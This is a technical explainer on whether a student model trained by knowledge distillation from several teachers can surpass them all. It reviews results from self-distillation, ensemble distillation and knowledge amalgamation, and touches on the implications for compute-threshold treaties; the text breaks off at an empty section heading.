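# Multi-Teacher Distillation and Whether a Student Can Surpass All Its Teachers

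## What distillation is and what counts as surpassing a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to cut costs, since a small student can keep much of a large teacher's accuracy and is far cheaper to run. In multi-teacher distillation, the student imitates several models, which may be near-copies of one another or specialists in different subjects.

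A student with several teachers can probably learn more than the best of them could teach it, so it may surpass them all. Each teacher may be right where the others are wrong, and most students also learn from material that no teacher supplied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that distillation "cannot be directly used to advance state-of-the-art model capabilities", because it needs a teacher that already exists. Distillation does need a teacher, but this limits the student to its best teacher's level only if the student can learn nothing from other sources.

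Whether a student can surpass all its teachers matters for proposals to halt large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a ban on runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Many smaller models would remain under such a rule, and if a student could surpass all of them, developers might keep raising capability without starting a forbidden run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and argues that enforcement gets harder as dangerous capabilities require less computation.

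### Models, labels and training

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically by running through examples and changing them a little after each mistake. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. A true label comes from a human annotator or a checked result rather than from a teacher.

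Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. In it, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check of the answer.

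### Learning from one teacher

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published an early version of distillation in 2006, calling it model compression. Their teacher was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, describes how they passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, collected its scores and trained one small network to reproduce them. The small network had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and was often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

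That form starts with the teacher's probabilities. For a given input the teacher computes a score $z_k$ for every possible answer $k$, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph for which the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, are 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The true label contains only "cat", while the soft labels also indicate that this animal looks more like a fox than a dog. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the same scores to about 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, so the unlikely answers count for more in training. The student trains at the teacher's temperature and goes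 back to 1 afterwards.

Training then reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence, with $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the student and teacher give every answer the same probability. A student might also give cat 0.72 but swap the teacher's probabilities for fox and dog. Judged by the true label, it is as good as a perfect copy of the teacher, since both give the right answer the same probability. But the KL divergence is about 0.17 (in natural logarithms), so training will correct the swap.

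When true labels are available, the full loss adds them in:

$$L = -\log p_S(y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

Here $y$ is the true answer and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the teacher's term. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft ones. They computed the true-label term at temperature 1 and multiplied the soft term by $\tau^2$, because its gradients otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.

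Soft labels can teach a student about a class it has never seen. In one test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student's built-in tendency to answer "3" was then far too low, but once they raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose the size of that correction using the test set itself, which inflates the figure somewhat. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

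A student that reduced the KL divergence to zero on every possible input would duplicate the teacher, with "exactly the same predictions and mistakes", as Ba and Caruana put it. So a student trained only to match one teacher cannot surpass it if the match is perfect. A better student needs either a target that is better than any one teacher, or an imperfect match that differs from the teacher in ways that improve its predictions. Hinton and colleagues noticed the second possibility early, observing that a small student usually cannot match the soft labels exactly and that it helps if the true labels shift its errors towards the correct answer.

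For language models, the same loss applies at each token, because the model produces a new set of probabilities for each one. Alternatively, the teacher can write whole answers, which the student treats as true labels. This is cruder but requires only the teacher's text. The review by Fang and colleagues describes a weakness of matching token by token on a fixed text. The student continues someone else's sentences in training but its own in use, and early mistakes accumulate. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token.

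### Learning from several

The oldest way of using several teachers is to average them. With $M$ teachers the target becomes

$$p_{\mathrm{avg}}(k) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p_m(k), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m = 1$$

where equal weights $w_m$ are the simplest choice. An average can be right where every teacher is wrong. Suppose one teacher gives the answers x, y and z probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The first would answer x and the second z, but the average puts y on top with 0.4. If y is correct, the student's target is better than either source.

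Averaging can also do harm, because teachers that are weak in a subject dilute a specialist's confident prediction. Routing avoids this by sending each input to a single teacher, usually the one whose subject matches, but that teacher is sometimes wrong when another is right. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li et al., 2026) tested three specialists on questions in chemistry, physics and materials science. The specialist for the subject was correct on 52.9% of the training questions, while at least one of the three was correct on 65.7%. Routing by subject would therefore have chosen a wrong teacher when another was correct on roughly one question in eight.

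A third option is to train the student on a pooled collection of solutions written by all the teachers. Developers can first filter out answers that fail a check. He et al. apply the check to the teachers themselves, and let a teacher comment on the student's attempt at a question only if the teacher's own answer was correct. Mixtures are possible too. *Language-Specialized Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Multilingual LLM-Based ASR* (Xie, Song et al., 2026) ranks its speech-recognition teachers for each group of languages and, in one version, weights the top three at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

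### Five standards of comparison

Suppose teacher A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in coding, teacher B scores 50 in mathematics and 90 in coding, and their student scores 80 in both. The student's average of 80 is higher than each teacher's average of 70, but A is still better at mathematics and B at coding. Whether the student has surpassed its teachers depends on the standard, and five standards are in common use or close to it.

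| Standard | Score the student has to beat | In the example | Student at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average teacher | Mean of all the teachers' scores | 70 | Above |
| Best single teacher | Score of the teacher with the highest average over all tasks | 70 | Above |
| Best teacher per task | For each task, the score of whichever teacher does best on it | 90 | Below |
| Ensemble | Score of the teachers' averaged predictions or their vote | Depends on how they combine | Undecided |
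| At least one teacher correct | Share of questions that some teacher answers correctly | 90 to 100 | Below |

The last row gives a range because the subject scores don't determine which questions each teacher gets right. In mathematics, the two teachers together cover 90 questions if A also answers correctly all 50 that B does, and all 100 if B's 50 include the ten that A missed.

If A and B vote and disagreements are settled at random, the ensemble scores 70 on average, no better than either teacher alone. If each is confident in its own subject and hesitant in the other, averaging their probabilities favors the expert's answer, and the ensemble scores close to 90. Ensembles of similar networks behave more predictably. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks of one design and distilled them into an eleventh. The student classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, which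 was better than a typical single network of that design (58.9%) but slightly worse than the ensemble (61.1%).

Apart from the ensemble, the table lists the standards from lowest to highest, so a student that meets one also meets those listed before it. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the standards can be, using nine tests of language models. The teachers were three specialists, in mathematics, coding and logic, all the same size as the student. Their average scores over the nine tests were 50.7, 45.0 and 51.6. This puts the average teacher at 49.1 and the best single teacher at 51.6, while the best teacher per task averaged 53.6. A student trained on the equal-weighted average of the three teachers scored 50.3, which beat only the average teacher. Routing by subject gave 52.0, just above the best single teacher. The full method, which also trained the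 student to match the teachers' internal activations, gave 54.4, above the best teacher per task.

So the last student beat the best teacher per task by only 0.8 points on average, and it scored higher on five of the nine tests. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 50.8 against the mathematics teacher's 56.5. Papers that claim a student beat the best teacher per task should therefore specify whether it did so on average or on every task. Xie and colleagues call the best teacher per task the "best-teacher oracle". Their student's average error over seven speech test sets was 4.45%, against 4.59% for the oracle.

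Beating the best teacher on each task is the first standard that gives substantial evidence that a student does more than gather what its teachers know, because a student that only stored each specialist's skill intact would tie. But a student can beat the best teacher without answering any question that all the teachers got wrong. In the example, a student that scores 95 in mathematics might have A's 90 correct answers and five more that B had right. Only a score above the share of questions that at least one teacher answers correctly proves that the student solved a question that no teacher did.

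That last standard depends on how many attempts each teacher gets. He and colleagues counted one answer per teacher for each question, and a second attempt might have raised the 65.7%. Xie and colleagues look directly for new successes by measuring the share of tokens that every teacher got wrong and the student got right. A student can have many of these successes and still trail its teachers overall, and some will be luck, particularly where there are few possible answers.

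### What else goes into a student

A student that clearly outperforms its teachers may not owe the gain to them. Its pretraining is often by far its largest source of knowledge. For example, the speech model of Xie and colleagues had trained on about 560,000 hours of labelled speech before it trained on 50,000 further utterances with its teachers. A student may also be larger than its teachers and able to learn patterns that they could not.

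Unlabelled data can also help, because a teacher can score inputs that have no true labels and so give the student many more training examples. Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled pictures to 50,000 labelled ones for an image task. They had no extra unlabelled data for a speech task, so they reused the original training set. Their shallow student had an error rate of 20.0% on the speech task, compared with 18.5% for its teacher, an ensemble of nine networks, and they attributed the gap to the lack of unlabelled data. A similar shallow network trained only on the true labels had an error rate of 23.6%.

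True labels can correct a teacher's mistakes directly, through the first term of the full loss above. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests for code, can correct them indirectly by separating good outputs from bad ones, regardless of their source. Both add information that the teachers may lack. To measure how much of a gain comes from the teachers, an experimenter needs to compare the student with a second one that has the same pretraining, data, labels and verifier but no distillation.

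## A student trained on an ensemble of similar networks

Experimenters can test whether a student can beat its teacher without outside help by giving both the same design, size and data. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) did this with image classifiers, and most of the students beat their teachers. Other researchers have used an ensemble of similar networks as the teacher, and the student usually beats each member but performs slightly worse than the full ensemble.

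### Born-again networks

Furlanello and colleagues first trained a network on true labels. They then trained a second network of identical design, starting from new random weights, on the first network's soft labels for the same pictures. Researchers call this self-distillation. The main test used four sizes of a network design called DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network got wrong.

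| Parameters | Teacher | Student, soft labels only | Student, soft and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 |

Every student beat its teacher, by 0.8 to 1.3 points when trained on soft labels alone. Adding the true labels made the gain smaller. The true labels provided little new information because the teachers already classified nearly all the training images correctly. The largest gain, at the smallest network size, was probably partly luck, since a second student of that size trained from different random weights had an error of 17.61%. For the other three sizes, a second run changed the result by 0.13 points or less.

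The advantage was less reliable on CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten classes, where five of eight students beat their teachers. The other three, which included the largest network of each design tested, did slightly worse. Two small language models also beat their teachers, but only when they were trained on the true next words as well as the soft labels. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because the language teachers, unlike the image teachers, were far from fitting their training data perfectly.

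To separate the effects of the teacher's confidence and the resemblances between classes, Furlanello and colleagues kept the teacher's highest probability for each picture and shuffled the rest among the other classes. A picture of a cat might then have a higher probability for rabbit than for fox. The students still beat all four teachers, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points. So the teacher's confidence explains part of the gain, and for three of the four networks the resemblances between classes explain more.

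A student might also outperform its teacher because the teacher was badly trained. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, found that several earlier studies had used weak teachers, and that a well-tuned ordinary network could beat the students in those studies. They trained better teachers and repeated the test. After one round of self-distillation, the accuracy of their strongest network rose from 78.22% to 80.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.16% to 97.40% on CIFAR-10.

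### The multi-view theory

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains these gains and those of ensembles with one theory. Ten networks with the same design and training data can all classify the training set perfectly and score almost the same on new pictures, yet averaging their outputs gives a score up to five points higher. The networks must therefore have learned different things. A single student of the same design can then learn much of this from the ensemble, so it had the capacity to do so. The theory has to explain why it did not learn the same things from the true labels.

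They answer that many classes have several features, or "views", any one of which is enough for recognition. A car is recognisable by its wheels, headlights or windows. An ordinary network stops learning new features for a class once it has learned one that works for most pictures.

Suppose there are two classes with two features each. Cars have wheels and headlights, and cats have eyes and ears. Of every 100 pictures in a class, 80 show both features, 10 show only the first and 10 show only the second. Each picture also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength. For instance, a headlight may look slightly like a cat's eye.

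A network's random starting weights favour one feature in each class, say wheels for cars and ears for cats. These features are enough to classify 90 of every 100 training pictures. Once the network is confident about those 90, they hardly change its weights. The other ten are too few for it to learn the missing features, so it memorises them by their incidental details. It ends up 100% accurate on the training pictures and 90% accurate on new ones.

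Another network, with other starting weights, may learn headlights and eyes. If each network picks one of a class's two features at random, the probability that $L$ networks all pick the same one is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L} = 2^{\,1-L}$$

If each network independently learns one of a class's two features with equal probability, the chance that all of them learn the same one is 50% for two networks and 0.2% for ten. An ensemble of ten will therefore almost certainly have learned both features.

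Distillation passes this knowledge on through the small scores the ensemble gives to wrong classes. For example, a picture of a car might show its wheels and headlights, with one headlight looking slightly like a cat's eye. The ensemble scores car and cat in the ratio 2 to 0.1, with the wheels and headlights each contributing 1 to the car score. A student that recognizes cats only by their ears gives cat a score of 0. Training on the true label wouldn't change this, because the student already classifies the picture correctly. To reproduce the 0.1, however, it has to learn what a cat's eye looks like. It learns a feature of cats from a picture of a car, much as the student of Hinton and colleagues learned about 3s from pictures of other digits.

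### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove

The theorems cover a more general version of the example, with a very large number of classes, each with two features. A share $1-\mu$ of the pictures contains both features of the class at full strength, and in the remaining share $\mu$ one of them is nearly absent. Features of other classes appear only weakly, and every label is correct. The networks have two layers and learn by gradient descent, the usual method of small repeated corrections, from random starting weights. Under these conditions all the networks below classify the training data perfectly with high probability. Their errors on new data differ:

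| Network | Proved test error | Equivalent in the example ($\mu$ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49$\mu$ to 0.51$\mu$ | About 10% |
| Ensemble | At most 0.001$\mu$ | Almost none |
| Student of the ensemble | At most 0.001$\mu$ | Almost none |
| Self-distilled student | At most 0.26$\mu$ | About 5% |

The result for self-distillation follows from the formula above. Two independent networks learn different features in about half of the classes. If the student combines its own features with its teacher's, it will have both features in those classes, and its errors will fall by half. This proof also assumes that the two features of a class are about equally strong.

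In the self-distillation theorem, the student first learns its own features by training on true labels, then learns to match its teacher. The ensemble's student also has a true-label term in its loss, so the proofs do not cover students that learn only from teachers. They also give no reason to expect a student to beat its ensemble, because both have the same error bound.

### Evidence for and against the theory

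Allen-Zhu and Li tested several consequences of the theory on real networks. For one network design on CIFAR-100, a single network scored 76.38% and an ensemble of ten scored 81.13%. Training the ten members together as one large network gave only 73.18%, which suggests that the ensemble does not do better merely because it is larger. The theory also implies that students of the same ensemble should learn much the same features. An ensemble of ten such students scored 80.35%, no better than the original ensemble. On artificial data without multiple views, averaging several networks brought no benefit.

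Their results also show that a student can get most of this gain from one teacher. Across six network designs on CIFAR-100, a student with one teacher improved by 66% to 93% as much as a student of the ten-network ensemble. For the largest design, a single network scored 81.51%, the self-distilled student 83.56% and the ensemble's student 83.81%. Their theory implies that one teacher should give only about half the benefit of a large ensemble.

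Pham and colleagues object that if every new student adds features of its own, repeated self-distillation should keep improving accuracy into a third or fourth generation. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy rose from 95.57% for the first teacher to 95.84% for its student, then fell to 95.60% and 95.59% in the next two generations. The objection has some force but is not conclusive. If the theorem extended to later rounds, each gain would be half the previous one, and the second would be too small to distinguish from chance here. But the theory doesn't explain why most of the first gain disappeared. In other settings, later rounds helped slightly, and the born-again networks improved unevenly for up to three generations.

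Pham and colleagues suggest instead that self-distillation leads the student to a flatter minimum, a setting of the weights where small changes do little harm. Networks at flatter minima often do better on new data. A training method that looks for flat minima directly, with no teacher, reached 96.25% in the same setting, more than any self-distilled student. Better ordinary training may therefore provide some of what a student gains from its teacher.

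A student may also surpass its teacher because distillation corrects errors in the training labels. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) discusses this explanation alongside the information in soft labels. A teacher's prediction for a mislabelled picture partly reflects similar pictures with correct labels, so the student may receive a better target than the teacher did. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, this correction fails when the share of wrong labels gets close enough to half, because similar examples with wrong labels mislead the student. A student that extrapolates beyond the teacher's predictions by the right amount can still reach 100% accuracy for any share of wrong labels below half.

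There is still no general rule for when self-distillation must help. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) gives a complete answer only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

### Baby Llama

The clearest claim that a student surpassed its whole ensemble comes from *Baby Llama* (Timiryasov and Tastet, 2023), a very small language model built for a contest in training models on about as much language as a child encounters. The training set had 10 million words, mostly transcribed speech and children's books. The two teachers, a GPT-2 model with 705 million parameters and a LLaMA model with 360 million, were trained only on this text. The student was a LLaMA model with 58 million parameters. It started from random weights, and its loss gave equal weight to the true next tokens and to the teachers' averaged predictions.

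Timiryasov and Tastet tested the models on BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. On average across the 12 main tasks, the student scored 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for the GPT-2 teacher, 69.6% for the LLaMA teacher, and 71.8% for the ensemble of both. The same 58-million-parameter model as the student, trained without distillation, scored 70.3%. Taking the better teacher's score on each task gives an average of 72.1%, still below the student's, although the student trailed the better teacher on four tasks.

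The student did beat the ensemble, but most of its lead comes from three tasks, on irregular word forms, quantifiers and subject-verb agreement. The scores come from one student, so chance may have played a part. The teachers were also weak for their size, since the small model beat the larger LLaMA even without distillation. They had more parameters, by far, than there were words in the training data, and no one had systematically searched for good training settings.

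Tastet and Timiryasov (2024), in *BabyLlama-2*, addressed some of these doubts. This time the student and both teachers had the same design and 345 million parameters, and the loss again included the true next tokens. In one run the student averaged 64.0% on a set of language tests, while its teachers averaged 61.3% and 63.6%. In a second run, with new teachers, the student averaged 64.2% and the teachers 62.9% and 63.1%. They also trained 265 models with different settings to see whether better ordinary training could match the student, but the best of these scored 62.9%. The student's advantage was clearer at predicting unseen text, where the results varied less from run to run. They did not report the ensemble's score, so the results show only that the student beat its individual teachers.

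### Larger models and more text

Both Baby Llama models had more parameters than training tokens, whereas large language models usually train on many tokens per parameter. This difference matters in a theoretical result reviewed in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026). In a simple statistical model, distillation cannot beat training on true labels when there are more examples than parameters, but a well-chosen teacher can help when there are fewer.

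Real language models seem less constrained. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 29 per parameter. Its teacher was the same size and had trained on the same amount of text, but started from different random weights. Compared with ordinary training, distillation improved the student's accuracy on 15 tests by 1.5% and its prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text by 3.5%. For a student and teacher with 8 billion parameters, the improvements were 3.1% and 7.1%. These gains are relative, so 3.1% is little more than one percentage point of accuracy. For each measure, Lu and Liu picked the best of six weightings of the teacher's predictions and the true tokens, which slightly inflates the figures. Training on the teacher's predictions alone was generally worse than using both.

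*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested self-distillation with only 200 million tokens of web text. The student, which was the same size as its teacher, trained on this text mixed with new text that the teacher had generated. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student could improve on its teacher because it also trained on the original text, from which the teacher had not learned everything it could. The result therefore does not contradict the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

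A newer kind of self-distillation has no separately trained teacher. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes training a language model towards a version of its own probabilities that gives more weight to its most likely answers. This raised the model's score by 15.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 10.1 points on the harder MATH500. A teacher four times its size gave smaller gains of 9.8 and 8.5 points, although only the difference on GSM8K exceeded its standard error. Because the student improves by learning from a modified target, its success does not support the multi-view theory.

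### Whether a student can beat its ensemble

An ensemble is harder to beat than its individual members, and most students in these experiments did not outperform their ensemble. The table compares the student with its ensemble and with a network that has the student's architecture but was trained without a teacher.

| Source | Test | No teacher | Ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | CIFAR-100, smaller network (accuracy) | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% |
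| Allen-Zhu and Li | CIFAR-100, larger network (accuracy) | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | CIFAR-10, larger network (accuracy) | 96.70% | 97.20% | 97.22% |
| Kim and colleagues | Web text (loss, lower is better) | 3.57 | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Timiryasov and Tastet | BLiMP grammar tests (accuracy) | 70.3% | 71.8% | 74.0% |

The student's win over the ensemble on CIFAR-10 is too small to count. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the distillation ten times, the students averaged 97.06% accuracy, below the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, their students kept 40% to 84% of the ensemble's advantage over a single network, depending on the design.

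In the web-text experiment, the ensemble had eight members of 300 million parameters each, and a student the size of one member kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues also projected that a single model of unlimited size, trained on the same text, would reach a loss of 3.43, and the student's loss was lower than that. So a student can do worse than its ensemble and still outperform any single model that ordinary training on the same data is likely to produce.

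Adding more teachers does not reliably close the gap between the student and the ensemble. *Improving Respiratory Sound Classification with Architecture-Agnostic Knowledge Distillation from Ensembles* (2025) describes a student that roughly matched an ensemble of five networks at classifying lung sounds. With more networks, the ensemble kept improving while the student's score tapered off. Timiryasov and Tastet tried four and six teachers for Baby Llama, but got their best results with two.

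A student is most likely to outperform its ensemble when the ensemble has learned errors that the student can avoid. *Forget Me Not* (2025) cites earlier work in which students outperformed their ensembles when many of the training labels were wrong. Baby Llama may be a related case, since its teachers were too large for the little text they had to learn from and the student was much smaller. The student's loss also included the true next tokens, so the teachers may not be the only reason it outperformed the ensemble.

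## Image models that combine several specialist teachers

In knowledge amalgamation, unlike in an ensemble, each teacher has learned a different task, and the student has to learn them all without any true labels. For example, one teacher might tell sedans from SUVs and another pickups from vans, while the student sorts all four. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced this task in *Amalgamating Knowledge towards Comprehensive Classification*, and they and others soon reported that students beat the specialists at the specialists' own tasks. Those studies used networks that are now long out of date, and their comparisons often gave the student an advantage. Newer work combines foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. In this work, the student beats the best teacher for each task on some tests and loses on others.

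### How amalgamation works

The simplest training target combines the teachers' scores into one list. Suppose a picture shows a van. The first teacher scores sedan 2 and SUV 4, and the second scores pickup 3 and van 6. The student has one output for each of the four classes and trains to produce 2, 4, 3 and 6, so van gets the highest score. Nobody has to label the picture or decide which teacher should handle it. But the first teacher wasn't trained on vans and still produces scores for the picture. If it gave SUV a 7, the student would learn to classify the van as an SUV.

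Shen and colleagues also used the teachers' features, the internal signals that each layer of a network passes to the next. They ran pictures through two teachers of the same design and joined the features from each layer. A small network then compressed each combined set, keeping enough information to rebuild the originals approximately. They trained the student one layer at a time, so that each layer learned to produce its compressed features from those of the layer below. Because this method lets errors build up from layer to layer, they then trained all the layers together on the stacked scores. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of 120 breeds, accuracy was 38.4% after the layer-by-layer stage and 45.3% after joint training. A student trained on the stacked scores alone reached 10.4%.

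Matching layers one by one requires networks of the same design. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Amalgamation from Heterogeneous Networks by Common Feature Learning*, avoided this by using only each network's final features. An adapter for each network brings its features to a standard size, and a small network shared by all of them maps the result into a common feature space. The loss has three terms:

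$$L = \alpha L_C + (1-\alpha)(L_M + L_R)$$

$L_C$ is the distance between the student's scores and the teachers' stacked scores. $L_M$ measures how far the student's features are from each teacher's in the common space, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between scores and features. $L_R$ is the error in mapping the teachers' features back to their original form. Without $L_R$, the shared network could reduce $L_M$ to zero by mapping every picture to the same point.

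Ye, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Student Becoming the Master*, combined a scene-parsing teacher, which labels every pixel as wall, floor and so on, with a teacher that estimates each pixel's distance from the camera. They trained the student one block of layers at a time. For each teacher, an adapter converted the block's output into a form the teacher could use, and this replaced the teacher's own features. The teacher's remaining layers then completed the prediction, and they adjusted the student's block until the result matched the teacher's unaided prediction. The finished student has a shared trunk and two branches, which began as copies of the teachers' final layers.

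These additions do not always improve on plain stacking. *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on four text collections, each split between two teachers. Plain stacking gave an average accuracy of 77.2%, the layer-by-layer method 75.3% and the common feature space 75.7%. The same model trained on true labels scored 93.1%. Much of the shortfall came from teachers that were confident about subjects they had not been trained on. Running each teacher 16 times with random parts switched off, and using the predictions of whichever stayed more certain, raised the student's average to 87.9%.

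### The students' scores against the specialists'

Shen and colleagues split each of four image datasets in half by class and trained one teacher on each half. Every teacher was an AlexNet, an early image network. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly within each half.

| Collection | First teacher | Student | Second teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 60.8 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
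| Bird species | 53.8 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Aircraft models | 67.6 | 67.8 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Car models | 52.2 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 50.4 |

The student won seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Several of these margins are small enough that they could be due to chance. When the student had to choose among all the classes in a collection, it beat the teachers' stacked scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

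Ye and colleagues tested their student on indoor scenes and city streets. For scene parsing, the main measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Indoor teacher | Indoor student | Street teacher | Street student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing overlap | 0.448 | 0.458 | 0.521 | 0.535 |
| Pixels labelled correctly | 68.4% | 68.7% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| Relative depth error (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.289 | 0.224 |
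| Depths within a factor of 1.25 | 56.9% | 54.4% | Not given | Not given |

The student was slightly better at parsing and cut the depth error by 12% indoors and 22% on streets. But fewer of its indoor depth estimates were close to the truth, so it seems to have made fewer large errors and more small ones. A later version with a third teacher, for surface orientation, had an indoor depth error of 0.243. Another table in the same paper lists the error as 0.124 without explaining the difference, so that version's comparison with other published methods is unreliable.

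Luo and colleagues used four teachers, each trained on a whole collection. All were ResNets, a later family of image networks named by their number of layers. The student was a ResNet-50.

| | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's design | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 87.1% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 82.9% |
| Student of two teachers | 84.3% | 78.9% | | |
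| Student of three teachers | 83.1% | 77.7% | 79.0% | |
| Student of four teachers | 82.5% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 84.2% |

The student outscored all three smaller teachers by up to 5.8 points, but scored 2.8 to 4.6 points below the only teacher of its own size. Each added teacher lowered the student's accuracy in the subjects it already covered.

### Size, pictures and starting weights

The student's size probably explains most of the wins in that last experiment. In another test on dog breeds, Luo and colleagues changed only the student, from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, and accuracy rose by 4.4 to 5.3 points, depending on the pair of teachers. Shen and colleagues' student was also larger than its teachers, with about 70 million parameters against 57 million each. This difference could easily account for gains of a point or less. Ye and colleagues' student had about 28 million parameters, the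 same as one of its teachers, so its gains need another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the student trains on more pictures than its teachers. Ye and colleagues trained their indoor student on 10,000 unlabelled pictures, while the collection contains only 1,449 labelled ones, some of them set aside for testing. The student therefore probably trained on several times as many scenes as its teachers. Similarly, a student that covers both halves of a collection trains on pictures from both, while each specialist trained only on its own half.

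Luo and colleagues varied the pictures used to train a face-recognition student whose two teachers had been trained on different people. When the student trained on its teachers' own pictures, it scored 87.7% at matching front views of faces with profiles, just above the better teacher's 87.3%. With pictures from an unrelated collection, it scored 86.4%. On an easier test, it scored 98.1% with either set, compared with 97.8% for the better teacher. The extra pictures of people the teachers had trained on therefore explain the student's lead on the harder test, but not its lead on the easier one.

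The student may also have started from better weights than its teachers. Ye and colleagues started it with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, and took its branches from the teachers. If the teachers had started from random weights, this could explain some of the gain.

Luo and colleagues compared one student with an identical network trained on true labels. The student, a ResNet-34 with two teachers, scored 53.8% on dog breeds and 73.7% on a collection of everyday objects, while the network trained on true labels scored 53.0% and 72.5%. The two networks were the same size, so the gain came from the teachers. But born-again networks gain about as much from a single teacher, so the comparison cannot show that combining teachers helped. Testing that would require training the same student on the same pictures with only one of the teachers, and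 none of the three studies reports doing so.

The closest these studies come is adding teachers one at a time. Shen and colleagues divided the dog breeds among four teachers, and the student's accuracy on the first quarter of the breeds rose from 68.7% with two teachers to 69.9% with three and 70.3% with four. But adding a teacher probably also meant adding new pictures and using a larger student. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence, because adding a third teacher reduced the depth error from 0.252 to 0.243 in a student of similar design. However, that teacher was trained on surface orientations computed from depth maps, so it had learned about depth too.

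Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, ran the missing control on recordings of brain activity, keeping the student and its data the same. The teachers were an image model and a model that forecasts time series. A student trained on the sum of the two teachers' losses beat the better single-teacher student on only one of four tests. On a test of imagined speech, it scored 42.8%, compared with 56.9% for the student taught by the image model alone. When they first trained a small network to weight and merge the teachers' features, the student beat the better single-teacher student on all four tests, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. Combining teachers can therefore help when nothing else changes, but how they are combined can matter more than how many there are.

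### General image encoders

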